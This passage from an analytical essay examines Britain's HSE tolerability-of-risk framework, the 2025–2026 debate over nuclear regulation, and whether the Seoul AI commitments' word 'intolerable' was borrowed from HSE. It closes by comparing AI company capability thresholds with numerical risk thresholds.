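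The number therefore comes from a political decision about one existing place. That gives it some democratic authority, but it does not show that 1 in 5,000 is right elsewhere. A government might tolerate a risk from old refineries that it would refuse from new ones. HSE recognised part of this problem. It restricted the criterion to major industrial installations and warned that the figure might not suit a dam burst or a crush in a sports stadium.

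A limit for each site also doesn't cap the total risk across the country. If ten sites each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of such an accident each year, the chance of at least one in the country would be about 1 in 500 a year. In 1988 HSE tried to limit the total for nuclear power, suggesting that one considerable accident in 10,000 years from a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. It gave up this approach in 1992 because nobody knew the risks of future designs and the government would have to decide on power stations one at a time. HSE still believed that society could tolerate only so many reactors, but it could not say how many.

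### One plant on the scale

Suppose a company plans to store a toxic gas beside a housing estate. The figures in the last two columns are invented, and all the risks are per year.

| Risk | HSE's upper limit | Basic design | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of the most exposed worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Death of a person in the nearest house | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
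| Accident killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 40,000 |

The basic design exceeds every limit, so HSE would regard it as unacceptable. The company then reduces the amount of gas on the site and adds valves that close automatically if gas leaks. Together, these changes reduce each risk by a factor of twenty and bring the plant into the tolerable region.

HSE's limits apply to the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Although the gas is as poisonous as before, its toxicity does not make the plant intolerable if the company can control the hazard. But the safeguards count only as far as HSE can be confident that they would work in practice. If the valves turned out to fail often, the plant might return to the intolerable region even with the same design.

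Weaker safeguards that only halved the risks would not be enough. The worker's risk would then be exactly at the limit, but the neighbour's would be 1 in 8,000 and the risk of a large accident 1 in 4,000, both too high. The company could not make up for this by protecting its workers better.

Even with the full safeguards, the company must consider further measures and adopt them unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate. The neighbour's risk would have to fall by another factor of 12.5 to reach the broadly acceptable level, and whether the law requires that depends on what the available measures cost.

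Suppose a builder wants to put up new houses next to the nearest existing one. HSE uses stricter figures when it advises planning authorities. It advises against most significant housing developments where the risk to a resident is above 10 in a million a year, and it does not object on safety grounds where the risk is below 1 in a million. The risk at this spot is 12.5 in a million, so HSE would advise against the new houses even though it tolerates the same risk for the family next door. HSE justifies the difference on economic grounds, because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little, while making an existing neighbourhood safer can be very expensive.

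### "Intolerable" and "unacceptable"

HSE has used both "intolerable" and "unacceptable" for the top of the scale. In 1992 it called risks above a certain level "intolerable", but it also called a worker's risk above 1 in 1,000 "unacceptable" for all but fairly exceptional groups. In the 2001 triangle it labelled the top region "unacceptable", but it kept "intolerable" for the 50-death criterion, for the promise that industry may not impose such risks on people, and for its examples of banned activities. HSE places those activities in the "unacceptable" region, so the two words evidently mean the same thing.

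The 2001 document also contains the phrase "deemed intolerable", which appears in paragraph II of the Seoul commitments. HSE used it in a passage about chemicals in workplace air. At that time, regulators set a "maximum exposure limit" for a substance if it could seriously damage health and they could identify no safe level. Employers had to keep exposure below the limit and reduce it further as far as was reasonably practicable. HSE treated the limit as the boundary between the unacceptable and tolerable regions, so exposure above it was "deemed intolerable".

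HSE did not calculate these chemical limits from a probability of death. The data were usually too poor, so regulators set each limit at the level that was reasonably practicable in the job where exposure was hardest to control. HSE said the limits did not correspond to figures such as 1 in 1,000. British regulators were therefore willing to call a risk intolerable without estimating it numerically, provided they could set the limit as a concentration in the air that an inspector could measure.

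HSE has rarely used the top region to ban an activity outright, and it gives two grounds for doing so. The first is that a risk is so high and so hard to control that nobody could trust the precautions. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily, on this ground in 1967. The second is that the public refuses to tolerate a risk even though experts consider the precautions adequate. HSE's example is the ban on employing people under 18 in lead smelting and certain other lead work, which began mainly for ethical reasons and was later supported by public consultation.

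HSE may allow an activity in the top region to continue for "exceptional reasons", and it accepts that firefighters and other emergency workers may face an intolerable risk for a short time to save lives. A ban can also fail to fully deal with a hazard that is already widespread. For example, many old buildings contain asbestos, which somebody has to remove before demolition. HSE added that the boundaries can move, since a society may tolerate things in wartime that it would not tolerate in peace.

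### Has nuclear regulation become too cautious?

The present dispute is mainly about the lower part of the scale, and how much a company must spend on risks that are already small. Early in 2025 the Prime Minister commissioned the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to find ways of building nuclear projects faster and more cheaply. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), published on 24 November, makes 47 recommendations and diagnoses "extreme risk aversion" across the sector. The taskforce criticised slow government departments as well as the regulators, and argued that companies with a near-monopoly have little financial reason to challenge a disproportionate demand.

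Two of its proposals directly concern the doctrine. The taskforce wanted the government to define what risk is tolerable in the nuclear sector, and it wanted a test of proportionality to replace gross disproportion, the test British courts have used since 1949. As Nail pointed out on the day of publication, the second change could affect much more than nuclear power, because the 1974 Act applies the same duty to employers in general.

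In its March 2026 reply, *Building our nuclear nation*, the UK government accepted the taskforce's complaint but left HSE's framework unchanged. Ministers called the framework well respected and blamed the nuclear sector for interpreting it with growing caution, "without meaningful safety improvements". They promised an independent panel of experts to examine how the sector applies the framework, but told the panel not to consider changing HSE's general boundaries, which regulators of other industries also use.

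The government's main example was a target used by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses and inspects nuclear sites. ONR aims to keep the radiation dose that a member of the public receives from a nuclear site to 0.02 millisieverts a year. Ministers considered this far too strict because the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, 130 times as much.

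HSE's 1992 figures relate such a target to the three regions. HSE put the risk of death from a yearly dose of 1 millisievert at about 1 in 20,000. Regulators assume that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose (the linear no-threshold model). On that assumption, a yearly dose of 0.02 millisieverts carries a risk of about 1 in a million, the boundary of the broadly acceptable region.

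The same arithmetic gives a risk of about 1 in 7,700 for the 2.6 millisieverts that people receive anyway. The government can fairly argue that spending large sums to avoid a tiny addition makes little sense, and HSE defended the 1 in a million boundary by comparing it with background risks. But people cannot avoid natural radiation, whereas a company chooses to expose its neighbours. Ministers also went too far when they wrote that the target leads to safety upgrades with "no health benefits", because they are keeping the linear no-threshold model, on which every reduction in dose has some benefit. They could consistently argue instead that the benefit is too small for the price.

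The government also asked the panel to consider whether ONR should treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as automatically ALARP, unless there are compelling reasons not to. In 1992 HSE thought it unreasonable to consider further improvements at that level if they cost money. In 2001 it stated that companies must reduce even these risks wherever reasonably practicable, although it does not usually press for such improvements. At present, a company with a very low risk must therefore still fit a cheap and effective safeguard. Under the proposed rule, it could probably refuse unless ONR found a compelling reason to insist.

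The government did not go as far as the taskforce proposed on gross disproportion. It promised to define the term in secondary legislation under the 1974 Act, so that nuclear employers would know what it means in practice. It planned to consult industry and trade unions in the summer of 2026, finish by the end of the year, and maintain the present level of protection. Defining the term is a delicate task, and the government's own reply reversed the test. It described a benefit as not grossly disproportionate to the cost, whereas the courts ask whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

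A definition could clarify the law without weakening it, for example by confirming the factors that inspectors already use. But if the government chose a low disproportion factor, some measures that the law now requires would become optional, which would be hard to reconcile with the promise to maintain protection.

### Supporters and opponents of the change

The Nuclear Industry Association's *A challenge to the whole industry* supports redefining tolerable risk, and quotes the taskforce's view that the definition should reflect society's demand for the sector's work in energy, decommissioning and defence. This has some basis in HSE's doctrine, which has always tied tolerance of a risk to a benefit. A greater need for low-carbon electricity is a reason to tolerate more risk within the middle region, but not to exceed the upper limit, which HSE applies whatever the benefits.

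The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further in *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* and calls for the government to scrap ALARP. Its best argument is that regulators keep demanding design changes because they get the blame if something goes wrong with a design they approved, but bear none of the cost of the changes. The institute notes that Hinkley Point C underwent about 7,000 design changes and that France and Finland built similar reactors for much less.

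These comparisons do not isolate the effect of ALARP. The institute itself says that France also built the same design repeatedly, which would lower costs under any safety rule. It also claims that ALARP gave nobody an incentive to weigh safety against cost, but this is hard to reconcile with its description of the rule, which lets a company refuse a measure whose cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The complaint about incentives applies to how inspectors use the rule, and they could be just as cautious under a different one.

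A witness who defended the review before a UK parliamentary committee took a milder position, describing a system-wide problem and saying that the reforms should make developers use cost-benefit analysis proportionately. The Chancellor had meanwhile written to organisations across the industry to ask how they intended to increase their appetite for risk within the law.

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex oppose the programme. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that it rests on assumption instead of evidence, with safety risks played down and trade-offs denied. They also complain that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives.

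HSE's own reasoning supports that last objection. If people tolerate a risk to get a benefit, it matters whether they could get the same benefit more safely. In 1992 HSE wrote that a decision on the total risk from reactors should take account of the advantages and disadvantages of alternatives, such as burning fossil fuels. A government that wants the public to tolerate more nuclear risk because the country needs electricity should therefore be able to show that other sources would not serve as well.

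Stirling and Johnstone suggest that military needs are a less visible motive, since maintaining Britain's capacity to build submarines costs over £5 billion a year. In its reply, the government openly names the nuclear deterrent as one of the reasons for reform. But the cost of submarines does not show whether a particular safety rule is too strict, so the changes to ALARP have to be judged on their own merits.

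### The reforms in autumn 2026

The panel on tolerable risk was due to report by June 2026. At the end of September, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The centre listed clarifications of "risk definitions" among the items more than 90 days late.

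ONR has gone ahead with its own part of the work, a revision of its Safety Assessment Principles. Inspectors use these principles to judge whether a nuclear site is safe enough, and HSE's inspectors used an earlier edition to apply the tolerability doctrine. ONR consulted on the revision from 27 July to 18 September 2026 and expects to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026). The revision covers some of ONR's numerical targets, including those for radiation doses to workers and the public. The government wants ONR to take account of the panel's findings in the new text, so a late report from the panel would leave little time to do so.

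ONR has also published a policy on relevant good practice, the recognised standards that inspectors normally use in place of a calculation. The policy emphasises that good practice is a regulator's concept that the law does not prescribe. ONR says the policy will make regulation more efficient without lowering standards.

Other parts of the programme depend on Parliament. The government intends to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth in its decisions, and to create a commission that would settle disagreements between regulators. In Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2 September 2026), ONR described itself as the interim lead regulator until legislation could establish the commission. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) gives a target of the end of 2027 for completing all the reforms, subject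 to the legislative timetable.

HSE is separately reviewing its own ALARP guidelines. It began that review before the taskforce reported and does not intend it to change the framework's principles. If both reviews go as planned, the three regions and their numbers will stay the same across British industry, but nuclear inspectors will work with a narrower official interpretation of what the lower regions require.

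## Did the word "intolerable" in the Seoul text come from HSE?

HSE had been using "intolerable" for more than thirty years when sixteen AI companies signed a text containing the word in May 2024. The argument that the text took it from HSE has four premises:

1. The British government co-hosted the summit and published the commitments.
2. "Intolerable" belongs to HSE's doctrine and was unusual in writing about AI at the time.
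3. The people who shaped the text knew the doctrine.
4. The word does the same job in both places, marking the level of risk above which an activity should not go ahead.

Only the first of the four is certain. Even if all four were true, they would make coincidence harder to believe but would not prove that anybody borrowed the word.

### Who wrote the commitments?

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces a statement of 22 May 2024 in which ministers thank South Korea and the United Kingdom as co-chairs. Michelle Donelan, who headed Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), chaired the ministers' session with her Korean counterpart, Lee Jong-Ho.

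It is less clear who wrote the companies' text. In the UK Government's press release of 21 May, Lee said AI companies had established the commitments "in collaboration with" the two governments. "Intolerable" could have come from an official in London or Seoul, or from a lawyer or policy adviser at any of the sixteen companies, more than half of which are American.

The press release also lists what the commitments build on: the agreements from the Bletchley summit, AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI. All of these concern AI, and the list includes no safety regulator or safety law. This is only weak evidence against borrowing, because a press officer has little reason to trace a single word to its source.

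### What other documents called it

The best comparison is the ministers' statement, which covers the same subject and came out of the same summit a day later. In it, twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed to help identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be "severe without appropriate mitigations", and they repeated the promise near the end in almost the same words. Neither this statement nor the national leaders' separate declaration uses "intolerable".

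The two similar clauses set different thresholds. The ministers' threshold is the point at which a risk becomes severe, while the companies' is the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. A company may presumably run a severe risk that stays below the companies' threshold. This resembles HSE's scale, on which a risk can be serious and still tolerable.

In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Donelan explained that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would work together on where risks become severe. The companies' text therefore needed a word for a risk that somebody refuses to take. "Severe" was not enough because it describes only the size of a risk. Both "intolerable" and "unacceptable" have the right meaning.

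British officials had used "unacceptable" seven months earlier. DSIT published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide to good practice, on 27 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. It recommends that companies set "risk thresholds" to limit the level of acceptable risk, and gives the example of an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks or fraud from a new model. It also suggests that, before training a model, companies explain to the authorities why the training would not impose unacceptable risk. The word "intolerable" does not occur in the guide.

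In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) called the dangers "catastrophic risks", meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. Signing the Seoul text did not noticeably change the company's vocabulary. A year later, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarised the promise as keeping risks below "acceptable levels".

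Two other documents come closer to HSE's language. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues) appeared in March 2024, ten weeks before the summit. It compared Anthropic's policy with the DSIT guide and proposed that AI companies take their thresholds from the "maximum" and "broadly acceptable" levels of risk in other industries. "Broadly acceptable" is HSE's name for its bottom region. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks as a way to keep risks "within tolerable levels". It appeared nine months after the summit, so its wording may reflect the Seoul text.

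| Date | Document | How it describes the limit or the danger |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, first policy | "catastrophic" |
| October 2023 | UK government, guide | "acceptable", "unacceptable" |
| March 2024 | Anderson-Samways and colleagues | "maximum", "broadly acceptable" |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | "intolerable" |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul ministers' statement | "severe" |
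| June 2024 | Koessler and colleagues | "acceptable", "too much" |
| February 2025 | Frontier Model Forum | "tolerable" |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, later policy | "acceptable" |

"Intolerable" is an unusual choice compared with the wording of these eight documents. But the sample is small, and it shows only that writers on AI usually preferred other words. A writer could have chosen "intolerable" without taking it from HSE.

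### Did the drafters know HSE's doctrine?

The best evidence of a link to HSE is a single sentence in the DSIT guide. The guide suggests that companies use "risk acceptance criteria", which it describes as standard in many other fields. It gives the example of a company accepting a risk only after reducing it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which is the wording of the ALARP test. So by October 2023, somebody in DSIT or among its advisers knew the test and thought it might suit frontier AI.

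The sentence is only limited evidence of a link to HSE. The guide does not explain the phrase, mention HSE, or describe the three regions or the gross disproportion test. ALARP had also spread far beyond British regulation by then, so an adviser could have learned it elsewhere.

DSIT thanked nine organisations and four Oxford academics for their contributions to the guide. HSE was not among them, but the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Koessler and colleagues worked, was. Their paper on risk thresholds, which traces ALARP back to the 1974 Act, came out a month after the summit, so at least one organisation that advised DSIT in 2023 had staff who knew the history of the British test by mid-2024. The centre's director, Ben Garfinkel, also welcomed the Seoul commitments in the press release, but neither this nor the centre's contribution to the guide shows that it helped write the commitments.

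DSIT's officials had other opportunities to learn how older industries handle risk. *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a UK government discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, mentions researchers who wanted the AI industry to learn from healthcare, aviation and nuclear engineering. The government stressed that the paper was not a statement of its policy.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues made a much more specific proposal. They tentatively suggested that AI companies adopt limits in the range that various countries and industries set for accidents killing at least 1,000 people, and that DSIT, the American standards institute NIST or the Frontier Model Forum eventually write a standard version. In the survey they cited, the maximum tolerable frequency ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year, and the broadly acceptable frequency was generally a hundred times lower.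 An official who read the proposal in March would have had industrial risk tolerance fresh in mind in May.

Some people near the drafting therefore probably knew the general approach, but this evidence does not identify anyone who wrote the Seoul text. The wording also counts somewhat against a link to HSE. HSE's own documents use the word "intolerable" together with the British duty to reduce risk, whereas the DSIT guide, published in October, contains only the duty, and the Seoul text, from the following May, contains only the word.

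"Intolerable" might be all that remains of a longer passage. The sixteen companies may have been unwilling to promise to keep reducing a risk that was already below their threshold, or the drafters may have thought that a British legal phrase would mean little to a company in Abu Dhabi or Beijing. No published draft shows that such a passage existed.

### Before or after mitigation?

HSE applies its upper limit to residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after mitigation. "Intolerable" has the same function in the Seoul text only if the companies' thresholds also apply to residual risk, and the text contains conflicting indications of whether they do.

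In Paragraph II, signatories commit to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Read alone, this wording describes the risk from a model without its safeguards. On this reading, developers may still proceed with a model that crosses the threshold if they add adequate safeguards.

In the next three paragraphs, the threshold is a limit. Mitigations must keep risks "within" it, and a company must stop if the residual risk would not stay below it.

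An invented example shows when the choice matters. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a 5 in 10,000 chance per year that criminals use a model to cause a disaster. It then assesses three models:

| Model | Yearly risk without safeguards | Yearly risk with safeguards | If the threshold is a warning line | If the threshold is a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | May go ahead without safeguards | May go ahead |
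| B | 8 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | May go ahead if the safeguards are adequate | May go ahead with safeguards |
| C | 20 in 10,000 | 7 in 10,000 | May go ahead if the safeguards are adequate | May not go ahead |

The two readings can lead to different decisions about model C. Its safeguards remove almost two-thirds of the risk, which a company could call adequate if it treats the threshold as a warning line. A company that treats the threshold as a limit has to stop. HSE would also stop, because the remaining risk is above the line.

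The paragraphs can be reconciled if the company uses the threshold twice. It first compares the threshold with the risk of the unprotected model, to see whether safeguards are necessary, and then with the residual risk, to see whether they are sufficient. This reading fits the whole text if the threshold is a level of risk. It fails if the threshold is a level of capability, because restricting access cannot bring a model back below that level. The closing note in AGORA's copy of the text allows either kind of threshold, so it does not settle which one is meant.

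Most companies with frameworks chose capability thresholds, which serve as warnings. METR describes them as points at which an ability would pose severe risk and "require new mitigations". Models are expected to cross these thresholds as they improve, whereas crossing HSE's upper limit can lead to a plant's closure.

The confusion is older than the Seoul text. In the UK government's October guide, one heading describes risk thresholds as a limit on the risk a company accepts, but the paragraph below it treats them as results that "trigger" particular safety measures. The guide also asks companies to assess the risk that remains after they add safeguards, and warns that the measures they agreed in advance may not bring a model back within the threshold. As a partial solution, it suggests setting lower "buffer" thresholds so that a company acts before it reaches the more serious ones. The Seoul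 text has no buffers, but it does require companies to monitor how close a model is to a breach.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues made a clearer choice, which differed from HSE's. Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last. Under the proposal, a model would enter ASL-4 if its risk exceeded a figure in the maximum tolerable range, and ASL-3 if it exceeded a figure a hundred times lower. With the highest of the surveyed limits, these figures would be 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. Both apply to risk before mitigation, so the proposal would set a model's level of protection using a number that other industries use to judge what is tolerable. It adds that companies should keep mitigating until the risk falls below a stated threshold, which is much closer to HSE's practice.

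The Seoul text therefore matches HSE's use of "intolerable" in paragraph IV, where the companies promise to stop, but not clearly in paragraph II, where the word appears. If the drafters had carefully copied HSE's concept, they would probably have applied the word to residual risk from the start.

### Company policies, standards and ordinary English

The Seoul text's system of thresholds has a better-documented source in the companies' own scaling policies. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, the group that became METR, with advising on its September 2023 policy. It modelled the policy's safety levels loosely on American biosafety levels, which require stricter laboratory precautions for more dangerous organisms. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to comply with the safety measures.

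In the same month, Britain's Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. The responses came out on 27 October alongside the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, which describes "responsible capability scaling" as a new framework that several companies were already putting into practice. In its response, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic presents its September policy as an example and urges every frontier developer to adopt something similar.

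DSIT's guide of the same day turned the approach into general advice, much of which reappears in the Seoul text. Under both texts, companies should set thresholds in advance, consult governments about them, prepare safeguards, check the residual risk and stop if the safeguards fall short. The guide calls for thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them, while the Seoul text says only that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. Anna Makanju of OpenAI, one of the signatories, said in the press release that the commitments would promote practices like the company's Preparedness Framework, adopted in 2023.

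Governments also influenced companies. Anthropic wrote that its first policy followed the spirit of emerging policy proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Still, this exchange can be explained without HSE. The biosafety model also explains why the Seoul thresholds so often serve as warning lines, since a biosafety level prescribes precautions for dangerous work but does not forbid it.

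The scaling policies do not account for the word "intolerable", however. Anthropic wrote about catastrophic risks and safety levels, and DSIT wrote about acceptable risks. Somebody introduced "intolerable" between October and May.

The drafter may have taken the word from international standards. The standards bodies ISO and IEC use a vocabulary of tolerable risk that British practice partly shaped and that engineers in many countries know. In that case HSE would be an indirect source. The drafter could have used the word without ever having heard of HSE, and there would be no reason to assume that the rest of the doctrine came with it.

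"Intolerable" is also an ordinary English word, and British officials treated it as one. The first press release of 21 May quotes the phrase "deemed intolerable" without explaining it. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, released the same day, describes the thresholds as the points at which companies would consider risks "unmanageable".

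HSE distinguishes "intolerable" from "unmanageable". The ban on young people in lead work concerned a risk that experts thought manageable but the public would not tolerate. An official who thought of "intolerable" as HSE's technical term would be unlikely to replace it with "unmanageable". But a press officer may not have consulted the drafters, so the slip is better evidence of how the government presented the word than of where it came from.

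The companies and experts who welcomed the agreement did not treat "intolerable" as a technical term either. The first press release quotes 25 people, including ministers, company executives and safety researchers, and none uses the word. Yoshua Bengio spoke of "extreme risks", and METR's Beth Barnes spoke of development becoming "unacceptably dangerous".

HSE used the phrase "deemed intolerable" in 2001, but in a passage on workplace chemicals rather than in its definition of the three regions. This weakens the evidence that the Seoul text took the wording from HSE, because a drafter copying the doctrine would more likely have turned to the definition. "Deemed" is also common in legal and official documents, so a drafter who had already chosen "intolerable" could have added it without copying HSE.

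### How likely is it that the drafters borrowed from HSE?

The answer depends mostly on how unusual the word is. Suppose that, before reading the Seoul text, we put the chance that its drafters borrowed directly from HSE at 20 per cent, because Britain co-hosted the summit but many other people had a say in the wording. Suppose also that a drafter with HSE in mind would choose "intolerable" half the time, and any other drafter one time in five. The word is then 2.5 times as likely to appear if the drafters borrowed from HSE, so finding it in the text raises that chance from 20 to about 38 per cent.

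The rest of the Seoul text is evidence against borrowing from HSE, because it contains no tolerable region, no gross disproportion test and no duty to keep reducing risk. If half of the drafters who borrowed from HSE would have left these out, and nearly all other drafters would have, the chance that the word came from HSE falls back to about 24 per cent.

These inputs are guesses, and changing one of them can reverse the answer. If drafters without HSE in mind would choose "intolerable" only one time in twenty, the final figure is about 56 per cent. A wider survey of AI policy documents from 2023 and early 2024 would therefore be useful. If the word was common in them, there would be almost no reason to think it was borrowed from HSE.

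The drafters may have taken the word "intolerable" directly from HSE, but the present evidence does not prove it and makes it somewhat less likely than not. It is much more probable that they drew on a common vocabulary of risk, part of which goes back to British regulation. DSIT's use of ALARP shows that this vocabulary had reached the government's work on AI before the summit. The Seoul thresholds only partly resemble HSE's doctrine in function, because the resemblance depends on reading them as limits on residual risk. The companies' scaling policies and DSIT's guide are much better documented sources for the structure of the commitments than HSE is.

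Successive drafts of the text could change this assessment, because they would show when "intolerable" was added and what it replaced. If a DSIT official had changed "unacceptable" to "intolerable" and cited HSE in a comment, that would establish that the word was borrowed. Emails showing that DSIT had consulted HSE or the Office for Nuclear Regulation about the thresholds would also make borrowing much more likely. If an American company or the Korean government first proposed the word, a British origin would be much less likely, unless the person who proposed it had learned it from British regulation.

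## Thresholds without numbers in company frameworks

HSE states its upper limits as yearly frequencies of death, such as 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Most AI companies with a published safety framework define their thresholds by describing a dangerous ability instead, and leave out how many people would try to misuse it, how often they would succeed and how many others would die.

The Seoul text allows thresholds without numbers, but companies should also explain how they chose them. A company that gives no figure for risk still has to say why it would tolerate the risk from a model below the threshold.

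### Five companies' thresholds

METR's December 2025 survey quotes the passages in which companies define their thresholds. The table compares what five signatories wrote about biological and chemical weapons.

| Framework | Ability that crosses the threshold | Word for the limit or the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | "acceptable" |
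| OpenAI, version 2 | Gives novices meaningful help with a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | "severe" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | "severe" |
| Meta | Enables small groups with low or moderate skills to carry out complex laboratory work | "catastrophic" |
| Microsoft | Significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled attacker using a known weapon | "critical" |

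None of these passages contains the word "intolerable", a probability or a number of deaths. The companies accepted "intolerable" in Seoul but used other words in their own definitions.

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a limit on risk, because "expected harm" combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. But the passage does not specify how much additional harm is too much. Anthropic's 2023 policy put figures on the size of a catastrophe but not on its probability, whereas HSE's criterion for large accidents gives figures for both.

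xAI and Magic rely more heavily than the others on quantitative benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A benchmark score is a number, but it measures performance on the test. Somebody still has to work out what a score of 70 per cent means for the chance of an attack.

The companies explain their choices to different degrees. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could contribute to a disaster, then looks for the smallest set of abilities the model would need. OpenAI writes a similar analysis for each danger, and an internal safety group reviews and approves it. Meta describes specific scenarios, which meets the Seoul commitment to give examples. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while assessment methods are still developing.

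These explanations show why an ability is dangerous, which is part of what the Seoul commitments call for, but not why the risk that remains after safeguards would be tolerable. HSE justified its figures by comparing them with the risks of mining, driving and living near Canvey Island. Those comparisons have weaknesses, but they at least give critics something specific to dispute.

Crossing a threshold also has different consequences at different companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes Meta's thresholds as tripwires that lead to a decision not to release a model or to stop developing it. Anthropic and OpenAI use theirs as ladders, where each level requires stronger safeguards. This makes it hard for regulators and customers to understand why a company released a particular model. In American aviation, by contrast, the regulator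 sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every company.

### Why companies measure ability instead of risk

In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies define risk thresholds but not yet rely on them for decisions. At the time, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies with capability thresholds.

Under this proposal, a company first decides how much risk it would accept. It then builds a risk model, which traces the path from an AI capability to a harm. Finally, it uses this risk model to work out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the accepted limit, and makes that level its capability threshold. Evaluators can then test new AI models against the threshold without estimating the risk each time. American nuclear regulators similarly use general safety goals to decide which requirements to place on power stations.

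An invented example illustrates the steps. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that its model causes a biological attack that would not otherwise have happened. It estimates that terrorists make one serious attempt every 20 years and that 2 per cent of attempts succeed. A model that raised the success rate to 2.2 per cent would reach the limit, because an extra 0.2 percentage points, at one attempt every 20 years, adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful attack each year. The company would set its capability threshold at the test result that corresponds to this increase, or somewhat lower for safety.

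The example also shows why the method is difficult. An experiment would need about 80,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 2.2 per cent. The same model would also carry ten times the risk if terrorists made an attempt every two years instead of every 20.

Koessler and colleagues gave five reasons to set risk thresholds despite such problems. A risk threshold limits risk itself, which is what society cares about, whereas a company may set a capability threshold for an ability that turns out to be harmless. A company that measures the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, can hold both to the same standard. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide after testing that whatever risk it found is acceptable, and it commits the company to acting on the estimate. A regulator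 who limits risk does not have to prescribe particular safeguards, so developers can adopt better ones as they appear.

They also considered four objections:

- Nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers understand poorly why models fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them.
- A general-purpose model has countless uses, and its developer cannot reasonably answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators could restrict the thresholds to single events that cause large-scale harm, especially where no other company in the chain could be held responsible.
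- A company that must stay below a number has a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to give separate assessors separate parts of the problem, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that none of them controls the final figure.
- People disagree about how to value lives, future generations and the environment. But companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

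Because reliable estimates were lacking, they concluded that risk thresholds should "inform" decisions without determining them. A company whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to alert its board or a regulator, or run further tests, instead of stopping automatically. It could even keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates suggested was too lax, if it distrusted those estimates or the capability had large benefits.

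The exception for benefits weakens the proposal. Koessler and colleagues themselves observe that benefits should count in setting the limit, even if, as in HSE's top region, they no longer count in applying it. A company that invokes the benefits again after breaching the limit counts them twice. It can also reason backwards again from the decision it wants, which fixing the limit in advance was supposed to prevent.

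Since 2024, companies and legislators have adopted capability thresholds much more readily than risk thresholds. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies define levels of risk by what a model can do, and may also include estimates of risk. California's Senate Bill 53 likewise requires large developers to describe how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

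Estimation methods have improved slowly. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that splits an attack into steps, estimates how often each step succeeds without AI, and uses test scores to estimate how much a model would help. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyber risk. They still have not agreed on how to combine such estimates with incident reports and data on how people use the models. The first step of the 2024 proposal therefore remains mostly undone, and companies usually publish no risk threshold to support their capability thresholds.

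### An attempt to supply figures

In February 2025, five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed their own thresholds in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They took the word "intolerable" from the Seoul text and applied it to more than disasters. Their definition covers severe harm to public safety and human rights, as well as inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in social values.

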